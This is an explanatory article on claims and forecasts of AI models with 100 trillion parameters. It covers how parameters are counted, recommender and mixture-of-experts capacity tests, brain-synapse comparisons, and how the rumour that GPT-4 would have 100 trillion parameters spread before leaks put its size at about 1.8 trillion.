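# When will AI models with a hundred trillion parameters be trained? Forecasts, rumours and their track record

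## What does it mean to say that a model has a hundred trillion parameters?

A parameter is one of the numbers inside a neural network, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and most other current AI. Training sets these numbers, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Since 2020, people have repeatedly predicted, announced or spread rumours of models with 100 trillion parameters. By 2026, the largest models whose parameters outsiders could count had about 3 trillion. Whether a 100-trillion-parameter model already exists depends on which parameters are counted and how much of the work of building the model must be finished for it to qualify.

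### From six parameters to 175 billion

A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons, by analogy with the brain. Each neuron has a number, called a weight, for each of its inputs, and these weights are the model's parameters. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results: y = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

Take a network with two inputs, two neurons in the middle and one neuron at the output. Each middle neuron has two weights, one for each input, and the output neuron has two more, so the network has six parameters. Suppose the inputs are 2 and 1. The first middle neuron has weights 0.5 and 1, and gives 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2. The second has weights −1 and 3, and gives 1. The output neuron has weights 1 and 2, and gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. If the right answer was 5, training nudges the six weights a little in whichever direction brings the output closer to 5, then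 moves on to the next example. Raising the output neuron's first weight from 1 to 1.1, for instance, lifts the answer to 4.2. (Real networks also bend each neuron's output with a simple non-linear function, and many add an offset to each sum. The offsets count as parameters too.)

Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The little network's sums take six multiplications and three additions, or nine FLOP. In a large network, where each neuron has thousands of inputs, the total is about two FLOP per parameter, one to multiply and one to add.

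Language models do this sort of arithmetic to read and predict text in tokens, chunks that average a little less than an English word. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters in 96 layers. GPT-3 represents each token as a list of 12,288 numbers, and each layer holds the equivalent of about twelve square grids of weights, each 12,288 by 12,288. That makes 1.8 billion weights per layer and 174 billion across all 96 layers. Because the grids are square, doubling the length of the list quadruples the number of parameters, which is part of how model sizes could jump so fast.

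GPT-3 had about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from fifteen months earlier. Two more increases by the same factor would have taken the count well past 100 trillion, so that number did not look absurd in 2020.

### Total and active parameters

GPT-3 is a dense model, meaning that it uses every parameter to process every token. This takes about 350 billion FLOP per token. A dense model with 100 trillion parameters would need about 200 trillion FLOP per token in use. In training it would need about 600 trillion, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as much computation as processing the token. Designers have looked for ways to add parameters without adding so much computation.

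The main one is the mixture of experts, or MoE. Here a layer contains many separate sub-networks, called experts. For each token, a small component called a router scores the experts and passes the token only to the few with the highest scores. The attraction, according to *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026), is that the total parameter count can rise while the computation for each input stays under control. An MoE model therefore has two sizes, the total parameters it stores and the active parameters it uses for a given token.

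Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how far apart total and active parameter counts can be. Its weights are open, so anyone can download the parameters and count them. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, under 4% of the total. Most of the difference arises because each of 92 layers has 896 experts, and the router picks only 16 of them for each token. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model faster, gives dimensions that imply 3 × 3,584 × 3,072, or about 33 million, parameters per expert. Across all the layers, these experts have 2.7 trillion parameters, nearly the whole model, while the 16 picked in each layer have about 49 billion in total. The other 55 billion active parameters are in components that every token uses, such as the attention layers, which let one token draw on others, and two experts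 per layer that are always on.

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | 100 trillion (total) is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 67,000 times |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 570 times |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 36 times |

Kimi K3 has sixteen times as many total parameters as GPT-3, which is six years older, but it has fewer active parameters and does less arithmetic on each token. Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs, because different tokens go to different experts and all the experts have to be available. Active parameters determine most of the computation. A forecast is hard to score if it doesn't specify which count it means. If Kimi K3 were scaled up in proportion, it would have about 3.7 trillion active parameters when its total reached 100 trillion,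 and roughly 2,700 trillion total parameters when its active count reached 100 trillion.

A parameter count can also include embedding tables, which are lookup tables with one row of learned numbers for each item in a list. In a language model, the items are the tokens of its vocabulary. Kimi K3 has about 160,000 tokens and 7,168 numbers for each, so its table holds about 1.15 billion parameters, or 0.04% of the model's 2.8 trillion. Systems that recommend videos or products can have much larger tables, because they can keep a row for every user and every item. A table with 100 billion rows of 1,000 numbers would contain 100 trillion parameters, though a single recommendation would use only a tiny fraction of them. Training sets all those numbers, so they are parameters by any ordinary definition. At least one of the systems that engineers ran at this scale in 2021 and 2022 consisted mostly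 of such tables, so it was not really a bigger version of GPT-3.

### Why 100 trillion, and not some other number?

The number is well known because it is a common estimate of how many synapses a human brain has. Synapses are the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told *60 Minutes* in 2023 that humans have about 100 trillion neural connections and the biggest chatbots just 1 trillion (Fortune, 2023). TIME made the same comparison that year and said that, at the rate models were then growing, AI systems could have 100 trillion connections in less than five years. *Dive into Big Model Training* (Liu and Jiang, 2022), a survey of training methods, credits BaGuaLu, a Chinese supercomputer project, with 174 trillion parameters and remarks that this rivals the synapse count of a human brain.

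Neuroscientists are much less sure that the human brain has a hundred trillion synapses than the people who borrow the figure. Rose explains in *Neuroscience at Scale* that the round number comes from multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each, and that it appears more in popular articles and teaching tools than in peer-reviewed journals. Both factors are uncertain. A better count of neurons is about 86 billion, and a neuron may form anywhere from a dozen synapses to 100,000. Synapses are hard to count directly because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay shortly after death.

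Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, uses ranges from the literature of 30 to 138 billion neurons and 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron. Nowinski multiplies the two and halves the result, because each synapse belongs to a pair of neurons. This gives between 15 trillion and about 2,070 trillion synapses.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, found that most estimates of the number of synapses in the human brain fall between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* starts from the neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain, which has about 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each, or 140 trillion synapses. The neocortex takes up around 80% of the brain's volume but uses only 44% of its energy, so the group guesses that the whole brain has between 1.3 and 2.3 times as many synapses, or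 180 to 320 trillion. *Number of synapses in cortex*, an entry in Harvard's BioNumbers database, gives 360 trillion for the cortex alone, based on 29,800 synapses per neuron, though a comment warns that the per-neuron figure does not appear in the primary source the entry cites. So 100 trillion is at the bottom of the usual range, and a model that matched the brain's count might need to be several times larger.

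Matching the brain's synapse count would not mean much anyway, because a synapse is not a parameter. *Where is Memory Information Stored in the Brain?* (2021) does treat the synapse as the conceptual counterpart of the weight in the sum above, and neuroscientists often summarise a synapse's effect on the receiving neuron as a single "synaptic weight". But that weight shifts over several timescales with the recent activity of both neurons, as Carlsmith explains, whereas Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with its weights frozen. *More than MACs* (2025), a paper on brain-inspired hardware, similarly notes that an artificial weight leaves out a synapse's complex behaviour over time. The brain also signals in ways that bypass these synapses, for example through chemicals that spread through groups of cells.

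*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) concludes that the equivalent of a human brain is probably several orders of magnitude more parameters than estimates that count each synapse as one parameter. It cites an experiment in which Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to reproduce the activity of one pyramidal neuron, a common type of brain cell. The network needed about 1,000 artificial neurons and hundreds of thousands of parameters. At that rate, the brain's 86 billion neurons would take more than 10 quadrillion parameters, over a hundred times as many as a hundred-trillion-parameter model has.

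That conversion probably overestimates what a machine needs, because it assumes a faithful imitation of each cell. A machine may be able to do what the brain does without imitating its cells, and Carlsmith stresses that the most efficient way to perform a task need not resemble the brain's way. Hinton suggested that chatbots hold far more knowledge in their 1 trillion connections than a person does in 100 trillion, which is another reason not to treat the count as a target. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and biologists have had a map of them since 1986, yet as of 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. If a map of 7,000 connections was not enough to reproduce a worm's behaviour, there is no particular reason to expect something special to happen at 100 trillion unmapped ones. I would treat the number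 only as a memorable landmark.

 Its appeal is that people remember it.

### Four things the claim has meant

Even with the counting settled, "a 100-trillion-parameter model" has referred to four different achievements, some of them much easier than others.

The easiest meaning to satisfy is a supported size, the largest model that a maker says its hardware or software could hold, whether or not such a model exists. ZeRO, a memory-saving technique for training, is a smaller-scale example. Liu and Jiang report that it could in theory fit more than 1 trillion parameters on 1,024 graphics chips. With the resources they had, its developers trained a model of 17 billion, about sixty times smaller.

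In a capacity demonstration, engineers build a model of the stated size, often with random starting values, and run it for some training steps to show that the memory, the chips and the links between them can cope. This teaches them a lot about the machine but almost nothing about what such a model could do after proper training. BaGuaLu's 174 trillion parameters is the size of model the supercomputer could handle, not the size of a finished model. Liu and Jiang nevertheless list it in the same column as GPT-3. The next entries in that column, from 2022, are models of 530 and 540 billion parameters, more than 300 times smaller, so a trend line fitted to the column would be meaningless.

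Training is complete when developers have produced a model with measured, useful performance. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which is about 94,000 steps at 3.2 million tokens per step, and then tested it on more than two dozen datasets. A completed run differs from a demonstration mainly in those tens of thousands of steps and their cost.

Public release is a separate event from training, and it can come much later or never. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The 1.5-billion-parameter model had finished training, but OpenAI held it back for fear of misuse and published a much smaller version. The full model came out nine months later, in November, as ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) reported, so either month could correctly be given as its arrival date. Release doesn't always reveal a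 model's size either, because outsiders can count the parameters of a model they can download, but a company that only sells access can keep the number secret.

The meaning of TIME's forecast of 100 trillion connections within five years depends on these choices. If lookup tables and test runs count, models had already reached that number when TIME published the forecast. If only active parameters in a fully trained language model count, the forecast requires nearly a thousand times as many as Kimi K3 uses. Most people who ask when such a model will arrive probably mean something in between: a fully trained language model, or a similar general-purpose system, with 100 trillion parameters in total.

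## Has a model of this size already been trained?

Nobody has published a completed training run of a general-purpose model with 100 trillion parameters, or even 10 trillion. Between August 2021 and April 2022, though, three groups reported systems that could handle 100 trillion or more: a recommender system made almost entirely of lookup tables, a mixture of experts on a Chinese supercomputer, and a piece of hardware for which no model of that size existed. The largest model from that period whose developers presented its training as real pretraining, the main stage of a language model's training, had 10 trillion parameters.

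### A hundred trillion numbers in lookup tables

Persia, a system for training recommenders, is the best documented of the three. Lian, Yuan and colleagues built it at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, with ETH Zurich, and describe it in *Persia* (2021). A recommender predicts, for example, whether a user will click on an ad. Most of its inputs are ID numbers for users, videos, places and so on. The recommender looks up each number's row in an embedding table, joins the rows together, adds other information such as image or sound features, and feeds everything into an ordinary neural network, which makes the prediction.

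In the 100-trillion-parameter test, that neural network had 12 million parameters. The rest, more than 99.9999% of the total, were in the table, which had about 780 billion rows of 128 numbers each.

At two bytes per number, a table of that size takes up 200 terabytes. Lian and colleagues rented 30 very large servers from Google, with 12 terabytes of memory each, and spread the rows evenly among them. (In an earlier design each server held one kind of item, and a burst of requests for that kind would clog it.) For each ad record, the system works through these steps:

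1. One of 100 smaller machines applies a fixed rule, called a hash function, to each identity number. The result tells it which server has the row.
2. It fetches the rows and passes them to one of 64 graphics chips.
3. The chip runs the neural network, compares the prediction with what the user really did, and works out how to adjust both the network and the rows.
4. The adjustments to the rows go back to the servers that hold them.

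Persia's main idea is to treat the table and the neural network differently in the last two steps. Two records rarely need the same row at the same moment, so the chips can update the table without waiting for each other, and a slightly outdated row does little harm. Every record uses the network, so the chips wait for each other and combine their adjustments to it before going on.

The tests of Persia at 100 trillion parameters measured only speed. They used 44 million real records from the advertising company Criteo, which needed a table of just 540 million parameters, and reached 100 trillion by adding random, made-up identity numbers. As the table doubled four times, from 6.25 trillion to 100 trillion parameters, the number of records processed per second stayed about the same. At 100 trillion, Persia was 2.6 times as fast as a version in which the chips wait for each other at every step.

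The steady speed is not very surprising, because looking up a row in a huge table takes hardly more computation than in a small one, and the neural network didn't grow at all. At two FLOP per parameter, the neural network needs about 24 million FLOP to make a prediction, while GPT-3 needs 350 billion for a single token. The test was still a real engineering result, because it showed that the memory and network connections could handle a model of this size.

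Training this model didn't show whether 100 trillion parameters are useful. Random identity numbers contain no information about whether somebody will click, so the extra rows couldn't improve predictions, and Lian and colleagues gave no accuracy figure for the model. They probably didn't use most of the table, because using every row once in a single pass through the 44 million records would have required about 18,000 identity numbers per record.

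The largest model that Lian and colleagues trained on real data had 2 trillion parameters in its table and 34 million in its neural network. The data was 3 billion records of a week's behaviour by Kuaishou's users, most of it used for training and the rest for testing. The model scored 72.63% on a measure called AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (guessing gives 50%). The slower version that always waits got the same score, and a version that never waits got 72.16%. That difference of about half a percentage point matters because, according to Lian and colleagues, a drop of 0.1% might cost a company on the order of a million dollars. Persia completed training at 2 trillion parameters and only demonstrated capacity at 100 trillion. Metaculus, a forecasting site, resolved a question about hundred-trillion-parameter models as Yes in March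 2022, when the only candidates were systems of this sort.

### Have working recommenders caught up?

Lian and colleagues wrote that the era of recommender models with 100 trillion parameters was "just around the corner". The largest recommenders had grown from 1 billion parameters at Google in 2016 to 12 trillion at Facebook in 2021. Another five years of growth at that rate would have taken them far past 100 trillion.

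Published sizes have barely changed since then. *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* (2025) puts Meta's embedding tables at 675 billion to 13 trillion parameters. Meta's current ads model, GEM, has trillions of embedding parameters and billions of other parameters, according to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026). Meta (2025) called GEM the largest foundation model for recommendation in the industry. "Trillions" is vague, and companies don't have to publish these numbers, so one of them may have a larger table that it hasn't disclosed. But Meta was promoting GEM's size, so it would be odd for it to understate that size by a factor of ten.

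Growth seems to have moved to the neural network instead. In 2021 the neural network in Persia's largest real model had 34 million parameters. Meta's later design, HSTU, processes a user's history in roughly the way a language model processes text. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* reports an HSTU recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters that improved results by 12.4% in live tests. Nearly all of those parameters were again in tables, since the largest HSTU network the paper mentions has only 176 million, as *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* points out. GEM has billions of parameters outside its tables. A related ad-ranking model, launched on Instagram in late 2025, runs at a scale of about 1 trillion parameters and raised ad conversions by 3% (Meta, 2026). These models are finished and useful, but those with published sizes would have to be at least seven times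 larger to reach a hundred trillion parameters.

One recent paper does claim a large enough model in its title. *Massive Memorization with Hundreds of Trillions of Parameters* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a recommender that condenses each user's long history into a set of embeddings and stores them, so that it doesn't have to process the whole history again for every recommendation. The hundreds of trillions of parameters are most likely the numbers in these stored embeddings. For example, a service with 2 billion users that kept 200 embeddings for each user, with 256 numbers per embedding, would store about 100 trillion numbers.

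It is doubtful that those are parameters. In an ordinary embedding table, training adjusts each number directly. Here, a neural network computes the numbers from what the user has done, and can recompute them when the user does something new. They are saved outputs of a model, so they wouldn't count as parameters under the definition used so far. If the title refers to ordinary tables, this would be by far the largest recommender trained on real data, and the answer for recommenders would change.

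### Machines that could hold the model

People usually cite BaGuaLu as the example of a hundred-trillion-parameter model whose parameters are in a neural network rather than in tables. A team led from Tsinghua University ran it on a whole Sunway, a Chinese supercomputer with Chinese-made processors, and presented it in April 2022 at PPoPP, a conference on parallel programming. The model is a mixture of experts, so it could fill the machine's memory while doing little arithmetic per token.

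The conference paper reports a measured speed of more than a billion billion FLOP per second for a model with 14.5 trillion parameters. It also states that the system was capable of training a model with 174 trillion parameters, twelve times as many.

*Challenges and Measures for Efficient Training of Trillion-Parameter Pre-Trained Models*, by Ma, Zhai and colleagues, describes the same work in a journal of the telecoms company ZTE. Its Chinese abstract says that the team trained a model with 174 trillion parameters, while the English abstract says only that they "proposed" one. The Chinese title also says "hundred-trillion-parameter" where the English one says "trillion-parameter". The problems it lists are all in engineering, such as how to divide the work among processors, how precisely to store the numbers, and how to keep all the experts equally busy. Neither this abstract nor that of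 the conference paper gives a number of training steps or a test score. A team that had trained a model of this size to useful performance would surely have reported that first, so the sensible reading is that the work was a demonstration of capacity.

Other people leave out much of this when they cite the work. For instance, the survey table that puts BaGuaLu in the same column as GPT-3 omits the smaller model whose speed the team measured, and dates the work to April 2021, a year before the conference.

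The claim by Cerebras, an American chip company, is weaker still. In a press release of 24 August 2021, Cerebras (2021) said only that a single CS-2, one of its computers, could "support" models with over 120 trillion parameters. Lie (2021), the company's chief hardware architect, wrote the same day in *Announcing the Cerebras Architecture for Extreme-Scale AI* that this is about the number of synapses in the human brain.

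The 120 trillion figure seems to come from the size of a memory cabinet. Cerebras's design keeps a model's parameters in a separate box called MemoryX and sends them to the chip as needed. Tom's Hardware's *World's Largest Chip Unlocks Brain-Sized AI Models With 163 Million Core Cluster* says the box holds up to 2.4 petabytes and can store up to 120 trillion parameters, which is exactly 20 bytes per parameter. Training takes more memory than storage alone, because the computer also has to keep the latest adjustment to each parameter and a running record of earlier ones. Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, put the minimum at 14 bytes per parameter. So 20 bytes is a reasonable allowance, and Cerebras would presumably have announced 240 trillion if the box had been twice as big.

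Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, said that the company had built the model "with synthetic parameters", meaning made-up numbers in place of trained ones. He said that Cerebras had not trained a model of that size because it builds infrastructure and "there is no model yet". The company published no training steps, so the 120 trillion figure is best treated as a size its system can support. Persia did process real records, padded with random numbers, and reported how fast it processed them.

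### Ten trillion parameters in ten days

Alibaba's M6-10T is smaller than any of these, but its developers did set out to train it. *M6-10T* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a mixture of experts with 48 layers and 10,240 experts in each layer. Each expert has two 1,024 by 9,984 weight matrices, or about 20 million parameters, so all the experts together have about 10 trillion.

Lin and colleagues trained the model in about ten days on 512 V100s, an Nvidia graphics chip released four years earlier. By their account, GPT-3 had taken 10,000 chips and several months. Ten trillion parameters don't fit into the memory of 512 such chips, so the team kept many of the parameters in the host computers' ordinary memory and moved them back and forth. This slowed training to about 180 seconds per step.

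They got round this by starting with a smaller model of the same shape. All 48 layers used the same set of weights, so it had a forty-eighth as many parameters, about 210 billion. It fitted on 256 chips without using the ordinary memory, and each step took 14 seconds. Later they copied the shared weights into each of the 48 layers and continued training on 512 chips, letting the copies change independently.

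The M6-10T run had about 15,000 steps over ten days. If the two step times stayed constant, roughly 11,000 of those steps used the shared weights and 4,000 used the full set. The model therefore had 10 trillion separate parameters for only about a quarter of its training steps, although those steps took eight of the ten days.

M6-10T was also trained on little data for its size. Each chip processed eight sequences of text per step. Even if every sequence was 512 tokens long, as in the paper's smaller experiments, and all 512 chips were used from the start, the run would have covered about 31 billion tokens, a tenth of GPT-3's training data. That is at most 0.003 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3.

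Still, the model learned something, judging by the log perplexity Lin and colleagues report. Log perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. After the same number of training examples, M6-10T's was lower than that of M6-T, Alibaba's earlier model with 1 trillion parameters. It was also much lower than that of a second 10-trillion-parameter model, which they trained in the usual way for three days and only 1,300 steps.

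The M6-10T paper reports no tests of the 10-trillion-parameter model on practical tasks. Those tests used a version with 1.4 billion parameters, where the paper's method beat ordinary training given the same amount of time, with a perplexity of 23.6 instead of 26.8 on a set of Wikipedia articles (lower is better). The paper leaves open whether the large model's better prediction would make it better at anything else. M6-10T learned from real data and outperformed a smaller model, so it went well beyond a demonstration of capacity, but it's a stretch to call it completed training. If it were counted, the record for 2021 would be 10 trillion parameters, a tenth of 100 trillion.

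A later test on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, shows how little training a capacity demonstration can involve. Dash and colleagues trained a dense model with 1 trillion parameters for ten steps. They wanted to find the best way to divide such a model among thousands of chips, and say they weren't trying to train it to completion. Each chip ran at 61 trillion FLOP per second, about 32% of the theoretical maximum, and the speed per chip held steady as they went from 1,024 chips to 3,072.

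Dash and colleagues estimate that fully training this model, on 20 trillion tokens, would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. At the speed they measured, 3,072 chips would need about twenty years. Their ten steps used 1,600 sequences each. Assuming 2,048 tokens per sequence, that is about 33 million tokens, or 1/600,000 of the total. M6-10T ran for 1,500 times as many steps, though only a small part of the model processed each token.

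No new capacity demonstration of a neural network above 100 trillion parameters seems to have appeared from 2023 to 2026. Supercomputer teams now train smaller models more thoroughly. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) reports pretraining with trillions of tokens on Aurora, an American supercomputer with Intel chips. Its largest model has 220 billion parameters, about 1/800 of BaGuaLu's 174 trillion.

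The table puts the claims in order of size.

| System | Size | Kind of parameters | What the developers ran | Meaning it satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' recommender, 2025 | "Hundreds of trillions" | Probably stored summaries of user histories | A recommender that reuses the summaries | Unclear; probably not a parameter count |
| BaGuaLu, 2022 | 174 trillion | Mixture of experts | A test of what the supercomputer could handle | Capacity demonstration |
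| Cerebras CS-2, 2021 | 120 trillion | Made-up numbers | No training | Supported size |
| Persia, full size, 2021 | 100 trillion | Embedding table, plus a network of 12 million | A speed test with random identity numbers | Capacity demonstration |
| BaGuaLu, smaller model, 2022 | 14.5 trillion | Mixture of experts | A speed measurement | Capacity demonstration |
| M6-10T, 2021 | 10 trillion | Mixture of experts | 15,000 steps in ten days, about a quarter of them with all the parameters separate | More than a capacity demonstration, less than completed training |
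| GEM, 2025–2026 | "Trillions" | Embedding tables, plus a network of billions | Full training and daily use in Meta's ads system | Completed training |
| Persia, Kuaishou video model, 2021 | 2 trillion | Embedding table, plus a network of 34 million | Training on a week of real data, with a test score | Completed training |
| HSTU recommender | 1.5 trillion | Almost all in embedding tables | Full training and live tests on users | Completed training |
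| Frontier test, 2023 | 1 trillion | Dense | Ten steps | Capacity demonstration |

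## Where did the claim that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters come from?

The claim comes from a remark by Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, in August 2021, the month his company announced hardware for models with 120 trillion parameters. Feldman was relaying his understanding from talks with OpenAI, and he thought the model was several years away. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, contradicted him within weeks. But by the time GPT-4 came out in March 2023, millions of people had seen a picture that presented the number as fact. The real model probably has about 1.8 trillion parameters, though OpenAI has never published a figure.

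### From a remark to a headline

Will Knight reported the remark in his Wired article *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*. "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters," Feldman told him, adding that it would not be ready for "several years".

This forecast was second-hand, and Feldman had a commercial interest in it, because Cerebras's new machine looked better if models of that size were coming. He did have some access to OpenAI, since his company had talked to its engineers and Altman was an investor in Cerebras. But Knight's article doesn't include what the engineers told Feldman, so they may have been describing a plan, a distant hope or just the size of the brain. Altman doesn't mention the 100 trillion figure in the article. He was asked whether a model 100 times larger than GPT-3, which would have 17.5 trillion parameters, would necessarily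 be smarter, and he said it was hard to be sure but he was optimistic.

Alberto Romero, who writes about AI, read Knight's article and published his own, "GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters — 500x the Size of GPT-3", on 11 September 2021. He later reviewed his mistakes in an essay, *GPT-4*, in The Algorithmic Bridge. His headline omitted the "about" from Feldman's "about" 100 trillion. He also quoted Feldman's "several years" but then wrote that GPT-4 would arrive in "a few years". He now thinks the original wording should have made him suspicious, because nobody would call a year and a half "several years", and Feldman may have had a later model in mind.

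The headline also left out Feldman, so people who read nothing else couldn't tell that the number came from a chip company and not from OpenAI. The article got about 100,000 views, mostly through Google searches. For a while it was the only source apart from Wired, so a reader looking for a second source would have found only Romero's article, which repeated Wired's claim.

### A denial that was hard to cite

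Altman answered the claim in September 2021, at an online meetup with about 250 people, most of them from LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI*, drawing on one participant's notes, reported him as saying that a model with 100 trillion parameters was a long way off and that OpenAI was not aiming for that size with GPT-4. He also said that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than GPT-3 but would use much more computation, and that he expected most of the progress to come from better data, better algorithms and more careful fine-tuning.

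Nobody recorded the event, and the notes were removed at Altman's request because he had wanted the conversation to be off the record. Anyone citing the denial had to rely on reports of a deleted summary, while the rumour had an easily found headline. It is also unclear whether the denial came before or after Romero's article. He remembers it coming soon after, but The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* dates it only to September 2021.

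Altman's denial was still easy to come across. In *Rumor*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, daveshapautomator shared the claim that GPT-4 would be 500 times larger, and other users soon replied that Altman had said otherwise. One could no longer find the link, and another had a link to a site that was having problems. daveshapautomator conceded that the Cerebras quote might be a misunderstanding or speculation, but a later post in the thread raised the possibility that Feldman had accidentally revealed a secret.

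People also changed the denial as they repeated it. "Not much larger" than GPT-3 became "the same numbers of parameters" in one reply and "not any bigger" in an article another user pasted in. If the later leaks are right, those versions were wrong as well.

Romero didn't correct the claim until April 2022, when he published a second article that included Altman's denial. He also added a notice to the first article saying it was out of date. The second article eventually got about 200,000 views, twice as many as the first. But on 1 November 2022 a blog reposted the first article's opening, without the notice, as *GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters* (2022).

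### The two circles

Most people came across the claim in a picture that showed a small circle for GPT-3, labelled 175 billion, next to an enormous one for GPT-4, labelled 100 trillion. Romero saw the picture well before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, but it spread much further afterwards, when far more people were interested in AI. Two versions on Twitter together had 5 million views, about 25 times as many as Romero's correction.

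People usually shared the picture without a source. Juan_Olano posted it on an online forum for people learning about AI, credited it to a "LinkedIn post" and commented that GPT-4 would come out within a few months. One reply started to work out how much memory the model would need, which would be 400 terabytes at four bytes per parameter. On 11 January 2023 Simon Høiberg wrote on Twitter that GPT-4 would launch soon, that it "has 100 trillion parameters" and that it would make ChatGPT "look like a toy".

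| Date | Version | Size | When GPT-4 would arrive | Source given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Feldman in Wired | "About 100 trillion" | "Several years" | Talks with OpenAI |
| September 2021 | Romero's article | 100 trillion | "A few years" | Feldman, but not in the headline |
| Around the end of 2022 | Juan_Olano's forum post | 100 trillion | "Next few months" | A LinkedIn post |
| January 2023 | Høiberg's tweet | "Has 100 trillion" | "Soon" | None |

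The picture may be older than Feldman's remark. In *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, published by The Singju Post, the podcaster Lex Fridman tells Altman in March 2023 that it came from a talk Fridman himself had given when OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. The talk compared GPT-3 with the number of synapses in the brain and discussed where the technology was heading. Fridman said he had mistakenly said "GPT-4" instead of "GPT-N", meaning some later model, and that journalists then took a snapshot and left out the context.

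Fridman's and Romero's accounts fit together reasonably well. If both are right, the picture with its brain-sized number came from Fridman, and the belief that OpenAI planned such a model came from Feldman. Feldman's number may also have started as a comparison with the brain that he mistook for a plan, but this is a guess.

Altman rejected the claim again in January 2023, in a video interview with StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter. The interviewer had seen the picture and asked if it was accurate. Altman answered "No", according to a machine-made transcript, Hello AI Forum's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview (2023/01/19)*. He said that the rumours had been going at this volume for about six months and that he didn't know where they came from. Futurism and The Decoder both quote him calling the number "complete bullshit". On 20 January, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, posted a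 parody of the two circles.

### How large was GPT-4 really?

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's number of parameters when it released the model on 14 March 2023, citing the "competitive environment", The Decoder reported. All figures since then have come from leaks or other companies.

Ten days after GPT-4's release, Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023) reported that the model had 1 trillion parameters. The article cited eight people familiar with the inside story for its account of how Musk and OpenAI fell out, but it stated the parameter count in a single sentence with no source. Such a round number could easily be an approximation.

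In June 2023 George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving startup Comma.ai, said that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts with eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. Soumith Chintala, one of the creators of the widely used neural network library PyTorch, replied that he "might have heard the same". The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) took this as a sign that the information was credible. Chintala's reply shows that the number was circulating among well-connected people, but he and Hotz may both have got it, directly or indirectly, from the same person.

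The most detailed leak followed on 10 July, when Patel and Wong (2023) published *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* in SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip industry. They attributed their information to "many sources", all unnamed. The details of the design were behind a paywall but soon appeared on Twitter. According to The Decoder's summary, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which processed each token, and OpenAI had trained it on about 13 trillion tokens.

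Sixteen times 111 billion is 1.78 trillion, so this leak's total is close to Hotz's. The two leaks give different numbers of experts, so at least one is wrong about part of the design.

Patel and Wong also had an argument that didn't depend on their sources. To produce a token, the chips have to read every active parameter from memory. Patel and Wong calculated that a dense model with a trillion parameters would be too slow to keep up with fast readers, even on a server with eight of Nvidia's newest chips. Yet OpenAI was running GPT-4 at human reading speed on the previous generation of chips, for as little as six cents per thousand tokens. This makes it very likely that GPT-4 used only some of its parameters for each token. We can infer little about the total from this, because unused parameters don't slow the model down in this way.

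Nvidia came close to confirming the number in March 2024. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the company's annual conference that "the state-of-the-art OpenAI model" had approximately 1.8 trillion parameters, according to Chiang's transcript in *Think in Context*. A slide from the talk showed a model called "GPT-MoE" with 1.8 trillion parameters. Huang didn't name GPT-4 in that sentence, but AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia's Huang Says* (2024) reported that he had, a smaller case of what happened to Feldman's remark. Jim Fan, a research manager at Nvidia who had been OpenAI's first intern, posted that "GPT-4-1.8T" could finish training in 90 days on 2,000 of Nvidia's new chips, according to Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024).

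Nvidia supplies OpenAI with chips, so its staff had good reason to know how large the model was. But they were also promoting a product and needed a familiar example. They could have taken the number from the SemiAnalysis leak, which was eight months old by then and well known in the industry.

| Source | Date | Total parameters | Basis | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
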